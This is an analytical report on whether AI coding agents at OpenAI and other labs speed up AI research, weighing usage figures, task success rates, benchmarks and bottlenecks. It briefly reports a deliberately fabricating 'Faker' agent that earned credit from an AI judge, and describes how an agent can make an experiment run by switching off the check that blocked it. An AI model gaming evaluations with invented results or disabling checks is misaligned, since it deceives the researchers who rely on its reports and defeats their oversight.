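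The match is less exact than it looks, because each of the two project sets had only 40 tasks, so 5% means two completed projects. The step scores were also unreliable, because a language model awarded them. As a check, Bragg and colleagues included an agent called Faker, which did no research and made up the report, code and results. It completed no projects but earned 39% of the available credit on the easier set, more than the 30% GPT-5 earned in the basic harness. An AI judge that gives this much credit for invented work would be an unreliable measure of partial progress in training.

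The strict calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the project, but real agents can notice and correct mistakes. Suppose an agent with a 95% success rate per step detects four out of five of its errors and can retry each of those steps once, with the same chance of success. Its effective success rate per step rises to 98.8%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. Most of the remaining failures come from errors it does not detect. This is why Pachocki emphasises models' ability to recognise whether they are making progress.

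An early error can also affect the steps that depend on it. If an agent misunderstands the goal at the start, or uses a test set that overlaps with its training data, every later step may look successful while the conclusion is wrong. Repeating a step won't help if the agent repeats the same misunderstanding. People still correct some errors in tasks of the length that matters for the intern. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

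The models that Downey and his colleagues tested in 2025 are now several generations old. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reported a new round of tests in April, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58% overall and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 53%. Complete projects remained the hardest category, though its top scores had risen substantially. Opus 4.7 did 17% better on them than its predecessor, but took 54% more steps and cost 65% more. For this round, Ai2 used a stricter AI judge that penalised fabricated results more reliably, and rescored the older agents with it. The judge was a Claude model, which may have favoured Anthropic's agents.

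In October 2026, Edison Scientific published results for much stronger models on tasks in which an agent must reproduce the data analysis of a published biology paper from the raw data. A program compares the agent's files with the originals, so the agent gets no credit for a persuasive report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 0.523, and cost about $59 per task.

The largest recent improvement came on a science benchmark from Terminal-Bench, a community project whose tasks cover fields from biology to engineering. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. If each task consisted of 20 equally difficult steps, raising the reliability of each step from about 93% to 98% would account for the difference.

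## Whether OpenAI had its research intern by September 2026

OpenAI defines a research intern as an AI that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The day after the announcement, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's claim depends heavily on a person directing the work and on the work lasting days instead of months.

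The same article described OpenAI's evidence as mostly about spending. The September post does include success rates, but the figures that attracted the most attention measure how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents. Heavy use alone doesn't meet any of the three conditions. On 18 November, OpenAI published newer figures for both usage and success in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

### What an agent-workday counts

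By OpenAI's count, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so four agents that run for six hours each make three agent-workdays. The total is the same whether the agents find the cause of a failed training run or spend those hours repeating a fix that doesn't work.

Agents can also run overnight. The investor Tomasz Tunguz asked on his blog whether the apparent threefold gain might just be an AI working 24 hours a day while a person works eight. One agent running nonstop would log three agent-workdays every day, almost exactly OpenAI's ratio. Tunguz also noted that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, which would reach the same total in a little over six hours.

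Some coverage treated running time as output. Kahn wrote in *Fortune* that the agents produced "more than three days of research output" for each day that human researchers worked, but OpenAI did not measure output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interpreted the ratio more carefully, as a sign of how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, not how many people they could replace. Running time can even fall as agents improve. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time, the number of agent-workdays would halve.

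The ratio is also an average across the whole research organisation, so a few heavy users can raise it a lot. If nine researchers each use one agent-workday and a tenth uses 22, the average is 3.1, although nine of the ten are far below that. By October, however, running several agents at once was common. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But a peak may last only a few minutes, and the September counts included subagents.

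The growth in running time is more informative than its level. Until June, the agents' total running time was below the total hours of human labour. In October it averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI described this as an elevenfold increase, so the starting level must have been about half an agent-workday. Researchers would probably not have increased their use that much if the agents rarely helped. But the increase could have come from thousands of half-hour jobs, and OpenAI's definition requires agents to do some much longer ones.

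### Spending per researcher

OpenAI also reports how much computing power its researchers' agents use, valued at the prices it charges outside customers. It ranks researchers by this use, so the median researcher is in the middle, and a researcher at the 90th percentile has higher use than nine tenths of the others.

| Period in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
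| First week of January | $0 | – |
| Late March | $14 | – |
| Mid-August | $601 | over $7,000 |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The January figure and the exact August median come from Park's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a Korean summary of the September post. The March figure comes from Tunguz. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October values and their growth since September, which was 62% for the median and 105% for the 90th percentile. The September values are calculated from these figures. January is a poor baseline because many people are on holiday in the first week of the year. The median still rose more than fortyfold from March, a better baseline, to mid-August.

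Emberson estimated the recent growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which split a period into stretches and fit a separate growth rate to each. The figures in the table broadly agree with it. Median spending doubled more than five times in the four and a half months to mid-August, and twice more in the next two months. Between September and October the median grew more slowly than one doubling a month, though spending at the 90th percentile still doubled. Another year of monthly doublings would take the median to nearly $10 million a day for each researcher, so the trend can't continue for long.

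These sums can rise even if the agents do no more work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the increase could reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and their harnesses behave. A model that reasons at twice the length about the same bug costs twice as much, even if it finds the same answer. But OpenAI's data cover most, not all, of its agent use, so actual use is somewhat higher than reported.

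Zach Mink, a writer for The Rundown AI, thought budgets of this size gave a competitive advantage, because laboratories with early access to strong models can work out how to use them and then apply those methods at scale. He also thought the advantage was still hard to measure.

OpenAI uses the word "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. It is hard to tell how this affects the median, since managers who seldom run agents would lower it and engineers who run them all day would raise it. The broad usage also matters for the definition of an intern, because some of the tasks in OpenAI's data are engineering that supports research, not research in a narrow sense. Human interns in AI laboratories also spend much of their time on such work, so it seems fair to count it, but success at it is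 weak evidence of scientific judgement.

### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded at tasks its staff had delegated to them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and judged how each had turned out using what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts cases into categories. It counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of what had happened. Success rates generally rose across the groups from January to July.

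In November, OpenAI used an updated method and reported how often agents completed tasks without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. By October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. An increase of that size in seven months is unlikely to be a measurement error, though several features of the method could have made it look larger or smaller.

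OpenAI left uncertain cases out of its September success rates, which could bias them. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 have no clear outcome. Without the uncertain cases, the success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the uncertain cases failed, to 70%, if they all succeeded. A researcher may abandon a session because the agent was getting nowhere, or may use the result without recording that it worked, so the bias could go in either direction. It is probably larger for long and open-ended tasks, whose outcomes are harder to establish.

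A classifier that requires evidence of what happened after the agent finished should be harder to fool than the AI judge in AstaBench, which gave credit for invented results.

The time estimates are another source of error. If they are 50% too high, the tasks labelled four to eight hours actually take about two hours and 40 minutes to five hours and 20 minutes, and the agents look more capable than they are. Epoch AI had a related problem when it used language models to estimate the human effort behind contributions to Codex's code. It warned that such estimates are imperfect and give only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. For example, an agent may write an elaborate program that would take a person six hours to write, to answer a question the person would have settled in one hour.

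OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, and they learn from experience which ones the agents do well. In its November data, success without help ranged from 25% for one kind of work to 79% for another. If researchers had split their requests equally between those two kinds, the combined rate would have been 52%. If they then made 70% of their requests for the kind that agents did well, the rate would rise to about 63% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation may explain some of the increase.

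The choice of tasks can also hide progress. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before. As people come to trust an agent, they may give it harder problems of the same length, which would lower its success rate even as it improved. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give each new model the same set of tasks. The company called its measurements preliminary and wrote that success rates could be more useful than counts of activity but were "complex to develop and validate".

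### Help from people

An intern that works under human direction doesn't have to finish every task alone. In the six months before the September post, people intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents completed 60 out of 100 such tasks and people intervened in 32 of those 60, the success rate would be 60% overall, but 28% counting only tasks completed without help.

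The November figures are therefore a stricter test than the definition. In October the agents succeeded alone on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so their overall success rate was presumably higher. If more than half of their successes still involved help, the overall rate was above 70%. But the share of successes involving help has probably fallen as the agents have improved, and OpenAI also changed its method, so 70% may well be too high.

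A count of interventions does not show how much the help mattered, because it treats a short reminder about which dataset to use the same as an hour spent finding the agent's mistake. A supervisor who corrected a human intern once in a day would not usually consider the day a failure. But a supervisor with four agents, each needing one correction in a six-hour task, has to help one every hour and a half on average. This still fits the description "under human direction", but it leaves the supervisor few long stretches for other work.

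### Tasks of several days

The last condition of the definition is the hardest to check. A few days of skilled work is roughly 16 to 40 hours, but the figures cited here cover a day's work at most. The text of the September post describes results for tasks of up to eight hours, and the rates The Rundown AI and EconoTimes took from the November report also stop at eight hours. The rate OpenAI gave for day-long tasks at its developer conference, more than a third without help, is close to the October rate for tasks of four to eight hours.

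The September charts also omit any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This is a sensible precaution against noise, but it is most likely to remove the longest tasks, which people delegate least often.

The November figures allow a rough estimate for longer tasks. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks of about three hours and 35% of tasks of about six hours, so doubling the length cut the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a little over a third. If each further doubling cut the odds by the same proportion, agents would complete about 18% of 24-hour tasks, which are three working days long. The same calculation for March gives about 4%. The rate in early September was probably between the two, and closer to October's.

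This estimate extends a line through two data points, and long projects may fail for reasons that never arise in a six-hour task. For example, an agent might forget why it rejected an approach two days earlier. Still, the estimate suggests that by September OpenAI's agents had completed some tasks of several days but failed at most of those they attempted alone.

Outside tests are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI's agents could do in early September. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Their evidence is indirect because they published it almost eleven weeks after OpenAI made its claim, and because OpenAI's staff can use some models before the public can.

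### Which parts of the definition the evidence supports

Gear Live objected that OpenAI had evaluated its own work. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and OpenAI included several unflattering ones, such as the frequency of interventions. Park noted that leading labs often say their research is speeding up but rarely publish figures like these. An outside check would still be valuable and is feasible. METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October, according to The Rundown AI, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

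Self-assessment is least troubling for the condition about human direction, since nobody disputes that people direct the agents and often correct them. The success rates and the amount of work that researchers choose to delegate also support the claim that agents carry out well-defined research tasks, at least those that would take a person up to a day, if "research" includes the engineering around it. The possible errors in the method are not large enough to reverse this conclusion.

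OpenAI's claims about tasks that take a few days depend much more on its own word. OpenAI probably met its target on a literal reading of the definition, which sets no minimum success rate. But it has not shown that a researcher in September could give an agent a three-day task and expect the agent to finish it. To show that, the company would need to publish how many such tasks its staff delegated, how many the agents completed and how much help the agents needed.

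## Which parts of AI research the agents do well and badly

OpenAI's success rates for tasks of a given length combine very different kinds of work. A six-hour task might involve tracing a fault in a training run, rewriting part of the software that delivers ChatGPT's answers, or working out what a confusing experiment shows. In its November report, OpenAI also broke down the results by kind of work, and success rates differed far more between the agents' best and worst kinds than between three-hour and six-hour tasks. An autonomous researcher would have to do every kind, so its weakest abilities may matter more than its average.

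### Six phases of AI research

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published in June 2026. O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks and skills, and economists use it to estimate how AI might affect jobs. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher begins with analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so it can't help anyone track which parts of the job AI has taken over.

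Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled more than sixty tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases. They split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They also split tasks more finely where the work depends on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do such work. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development instead, but "writing code for experiments" would then have appeared under several stages.

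The invented project described earlier, in which OpenAI tests a rule for skipping uninformative training problems, involves work in all six phases.

| Phase | What it covers | Example from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Give the skipping rule more processors, or drop it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Think of the rule and plan a fair comparison |
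| Build | Code and datasets | Change the training code so that it skips the problems |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Watch the two training runs and restart one that crashes |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out why the model trained with the rule scored higher |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo for colleagues who might use the rule |

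The list also includes a rating of how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. OpenAI's definition of an intern is close to level 3, and its phrase for the 2028 system, "under human supervision", is closer to level 4.

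The ratings are the three researchers' own judgements, and they predate GPT-6 Astra by about three months. Epoch AI published them in a newsletter for more informal takes, with a note that its posts represent only their authors' views. The list also describes research as people do it now. Denain, Kwon and Ho point out that AI systems might not need to write memos for one another, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. This is less of a problem for OpenAI's current agents, because they work inside a human research organisation.

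### What researchers delegate

In its September post, OpenAI used the list to classify the tokens its researchers' coding agents had generated since January. Research and infrastructure code was the dominant category in January. Every category had grown by August, and OpenAI highlighted the growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output.

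If planning stayed at 1% of the agents' output while the total grew fiftyfold, they would be writing fifty times as much about plans as before. A classifier may also miss some of the planning, because an agent that writes code has to decide which approach to try first and when to give up on it, and these decisions might all count as code.

Token counts are a poor measure of importance. An agent might generate 50,000 tokens implementing the skipping rule, and a manager might then end the project with a one-line message. If the manager is wrong, OpenAI loses a good idea and the work behind it. An agent that checks a training run every ten minutes for a week writes about a thousand reports, nearly all of which may show no change.

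People at OpenAI still make the planning decisions and may rarely ask agents to plan, so the low share for planning doesn't show that agents plan badly. To find out how well agents plan, the company would have to let them propose priorities, and then compare their proposals with those of its research leads.

Anthropic weights research tasks by the time people spend on them, which avoids some of these difficulties. The Rundown AI reported that, by Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is nearly the same as Epoch AI's level 4. On this measure, a decision that takes a team a week would count as a week of work, however short the final message, but a good decision that an experienced researcher makes in five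 minutes would count for very little. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Success by kind of work

From 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, according to EconoTimes. They succeeded on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) and serving (delivering those answers to many users at once).

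Press coverage has made the lower figure sound worse than it is. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, is promoted with the line that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But OpenAI's rate counts only successes without help, so agents may have completed some of the other 75% after a correction. The word "complex" may also mislead, since EconoTimes describes the category as including all inference and serving code.

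EconoTimes doesn't give the number of tasks behind either rate, but a gap of 54 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 50 independent tasks of each kind, random variation would usually move either rate by no more than about 12 points.

Task length could explain more of the gap. If the October relation between length and success held across all lengths, agents would succeed on about 79% of 20-minute tasks and 25% of 12-hour tasks. A person might well need only 20 minutes to check a training run. Twelve hours seems long for a typical piece of delegated inference code, though some surely take that long. So length probably explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

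The 79% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the checks were on training runs with real faults. Most checks presumably find nothing wrong. If 80 out of 100 are on healthy runs, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 80% of the time without ever catching a fault. Epoch AI describes monitoring as a harder task, which includes catching problems as they emerge and restoring the run to health. If OpenAI counted a success only when an agent had dealt with a real fault, 79% would be impressive. It would be more useful to know the share of real faults that agents catch and, separately, the number of false alarms they raise, because a missed fault can waste days of computing on thousands of processors, while a false alarm takes someone a few minutes to check.

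### Fewer questions to the help desk

OpenAI also has evidence of agents' usefulness that doesn't depend on an AI judge. The number of new posts per day has fallen in one of the main internal messaging channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical support. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments noticed declining attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding sessions. OpenAI's staff report, anecdotally, that the agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

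This decline fits the growth in tokens spent on technical help, and it reflects what people did rather than what they said in a survey. Researchers whose experiments won't start need help that works, so they would probably have gone back to asking colleagues if the agents' answers were usually useless. The decline is more striking if the research organisation was growing at the time, because new staff tend to ask the most questions.

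Still, agents may not fully explain the drop in questions. OpenAI wrote that, to its knowledge, the questions had not moved to another support channel run by people, but they may have moved to private messages. The infrastructure may also have become easier to use. The team that ended its office hours did so to concentrate on other improvements to its systems, and those improvements could reduce questions too. The count covers only top-level posts, so it would miss a change in the length of discussions. If people now bring only the problems that agents couldn't solve, the remaining discussions may be harder.

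The answers can also be wrong even when there are fewer questions. An agent can get an experiment running by switching off the check that stopped it, and the researcher may notice only when the results make no sense. A human expert might have asked why the check failed. Anthropic has described a safer division of labour, in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

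### What researchers say about the agents

For its November report, OpenAI also gathered its researchers' views through interviews and a survey of 101 people. The interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common term for AI-generated work that looks finished but is poor or careless. They were criticising their own employer's product, so there is little reason to suspect flattery. But the complaints don't show how often the agents make mistakes, and interviewees may remember absurd conclusions better than sound ones.

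The same researchers value the agents highly. In the survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep access to the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical and, according to The Rundown AI, covered three months of access. The answers are consistent with the complaints if researchers can discard bad code quickly.

The interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

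This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's agents contribute to the design phase as well as to building and running. But it rests on people's recollection of where ideas came from, which is unreliable in research groups. "Helped to generate" could mean that Codex proposed something nobody had considered, or that it listed twenty suggestions and a researcher picked the one worth testing. The second possibility would explain how the same group could credit Codex with insights and still complain about its judgement.

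OpenAI also tracked how its researchers divided their effort. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. It linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack in July, so the increase is weak evidence that agents are especially good at alignment research. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy, not a full count of working time. The tally also sorts work by subject, so it doesn't show whether researchers now spend less time writing code and more time checking what agents have written.

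### Why the results are so uneven

OpenAI's figures show that agents' success varies a great deal with the kind of work, but not why. A natural guess is that agents do best when they can quickly find out whether they have succeeded. That would explain why they do better at troubleshooting, where an agent tries a repair and the program either runs or crashes again, than at research judgement, where a poor choice of experiment may look reasonable for weeks.

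The low rate for inference code suggests that quick feedback isn't all that matters, because the quality of this code is fairly easy to measure. The new code should give the same answers as the old code, but faster or with less memory. One possible reason for the low rate is that some faults appear only when thousands of requests arrive at once, so a short test misses them. Another is that the new code has to work with a large existing system without breaking anything, whereas in troubleshooting an error message often points towards the one thing that needs to change. The people who run a service with hundreds of millions of users may also insist on a higher standard before they accept a change, and an agent's first version may need a correction for style or safety even when it works. These are conjectures, which OpenAI could test by reporting why people intervened.

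A check can also come too late to guide the work. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Readers can trace an error like this to a specific line of a proof, but they may not be able to locate a mistake in interpreting an experiment as precisely.

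In September, Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers from outside OpenAI for his podcast, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, drew a related distinction between research with a clear, measurable goal and open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example was the origin of GPT, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion. DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, while Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, chose to train a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to human intuition, not optimisation, and said nobody knew whether AI systems could make similar leaps.

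John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought that people would keep the job of defining what they want longest. He said this is why the teams that shape a model's behaviour after pretraining need so many people, who have to judge how it should act in many different situations. In Epoch AI's terms, that work belongs mostly to the decide phase, where OpenAI's agents produce the least text.

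Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with both views. Pretraining has an unusually clear goal, which is to predict text better with a given amount of computing power, and researchers can test an idea on small models before training a large one. An agent that finds a better way to reach that goal is doing the measurable research that O'Neill described, whereas Radford's contribution was to see that the goal was worth pursuing.

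## How much the agents speed up AI research

An agent's idea about pretraining speeds up research only if it leads to a better model sooner than people would have managed alone. Three quantities are easy to confuse. Agent activity is how much the agents run, measured in agent-workdays or spending. Research output is working code, finished experiments and new findings. The rate of improvement is how quickly each new model surpasses the last. A laboratory could run ten times as many agents, get twice as many experiments out of them, and still improve its models only slightly faster.

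Much of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score their models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice. Benchmarks also do not show whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, or whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates.

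OpenAI's November report lists three measures under "outputs": lines of code changed, research experiments, and a capability index called OpenAI ECI. Only the index evaluates the models themselves.

### Code and experiments

In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. It cautioned that the amount of code is easy to count, but that it is uncertain how this relates to research progress. An agent may write 2,000 lines where an engineer would have written 200, and the most useful change in a week may be deleting 500 unneeded lines.

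The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Counting per person largely removes the effect of hiring. The rise coincided with the spread of Codex, but OpenAI noted that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

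More processors allow more experiments even without agents. If computing power had tripled while experiments per person doubled, the extra processors alone could explain the increase. They probably could not if computing power had grown by only half, unless the experiments had become smaller. August was also unusual because new security restrictions led OpenAI to move some processors from its strongest model, Astra, to other models. Experiments on smaller models generally need less computing power, so the record may partly reflect more small runs.

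Experiments also differ in value. A researcher who once tested two promising learning rates may now have an agent test eight. That is four times as many experiments, but they may give the same answer. The extra runs can still be useful if they show that the first result was a fluke.

OpenAI did not expect its overall progress to increase as fast as these counts. Its researchers have to design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and fit the ones that work into a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the others.

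### The bottleneck argument

Computer engineers have a simple formula, Amdahl's law, for how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up. If *f* is the share of the work that becomes faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents do 60 days of coding and troubleshooting ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 days, which is 2.2 times faster. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it could be at most 2.5 times faster.

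| Share of work accelerated | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

When agents help with only 30% of the work, making them another five times faster saves little time, and extending their help to more of the work saves much more. In the example, the 40 days that agents don't speed up go from 40% of the project to 87% as the other work gets faster. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

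As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula is too optimistic when computing power is scarce. A two-day training run takes two days however quickly an agent wrote the code for it. If researchers' agents also submit more runs than the processors can handle, the runs have to wait, and the slow part of the project takes even longer. OpenAI thinks computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

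The formula also handles new kinds of work poorly, because it compares the time needed for a fixed list of tasks. An agent might read every log from a month of training runs looking for odd behaviour, which nobody would have paid a person to do. The project then takes just as long but gives a more reliable result. Agents also create work, since someone has to check their reports.

Better ideas can raise the speed-up above the formula's maximum of 2.5. Suppose an agent works out in advance that many of the planned experiments would teach the researchers nothing, and skipping them cuts the 40 remaining days to 20. The project then takes 26 days and goes 3.8 times faster. The maximum applies only if agents leave the rest of the work unchanged, so their research judgement, which OpenAI's own researchers criticise, matters a great deal for the eventual speed-up.

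### Evidence from ordinary software

Economists have tested the bottleneck argument on software development outside the AI laboratories. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

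The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
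| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, no replacement is possible. In the standard equation for such estimates, Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. With the same shares, an elasticity of 0.25 would reduce the 2.2-fold speed-up in the earlier example to about 1.4-fold.

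The gains shrank again once the software reached users. The number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional applications may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them.

These numbers don't apply directly to OpenAI. The study relied mainly on public projects and left out most software that companies build for internal use, and Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to other fields. Counting releases also misses any increase in the number of improvements each release contains. And OpenAI has strong reasons to move people and money to whichever stage is slowing it down. Still, the study shows why it is risky to infer faster research from more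 code, since developers would have seemed 17 times as productive if judged only by lines of code.

### OpenAI ECI and the rate of improvement

OpenAI ECI is presumably the company's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* − *D* increases, and a third number sets the curve's steepness for each benchmark. The method finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

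This method makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests and follow progress after older tests become too easy. A company can also apply it to models it hasn't released. But the units are somewhat arbitrary, so equal gains on the scale may not be equally useful for research.

Public scores give some indication of whether OpenAI's progress has accelerated. Epoch AI estimates that the best score among all developers' models has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and reasoning models again seemed to be the cause.

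The trend has therefore steepened, but it did so in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist traced the change to OpenAI's models, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled and then stayed about the same. On this reading, the growing use of agents in 2026 has not yet made OpenAI's public scores rise any faster.

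A small speedup could be hard to see. The 90% confidence interval for the score of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, is about 3 points wide, or nearly three months of progress at the current rate. A straight trend line also doesn't prove that agents are useless. If each further point is harder to gain than the last, progress might have slowed without them. Growth in computing power could also have kept the line straight.

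Benchmark scores also may not reflect daily research well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared ECI-based estimates of the tasks that models can handle with OpenAI's own success rates from November. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates of task length were 33 times as high as those from OpenAI's data for the same models. For Google, the ratio was 41. Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at that rate grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied.

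Those ratios probably overstate the difference in ability. OpenAI's November rates count only successes without human help, and real requests include some that nobody could complete. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80%. But the comparison suggests that a model can gain many points on an index before it becomes equally useful to a researcher with a messy problem.

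### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's two main rivals have also published estimates, but they don't measure the same thing. Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

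Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned an automation level. The evaluator found no category in which AI worked fully autonomously. But AI was at least a close collaborator in more than 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The investigator and evaluator were both Claude models, so they may have made the same mistakes about what Claude can do.

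The 26% alone is a poor guide to the overall speed-up, which also depends on how much faster Claude makes the rest of the work. By the bottleneck formula, if Claude made that 26% ten times faster and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would go 1.3 times faster. If Claude also doubled the speed of the further 64% on which it collaborates closely, research would go 2.2 times faster.

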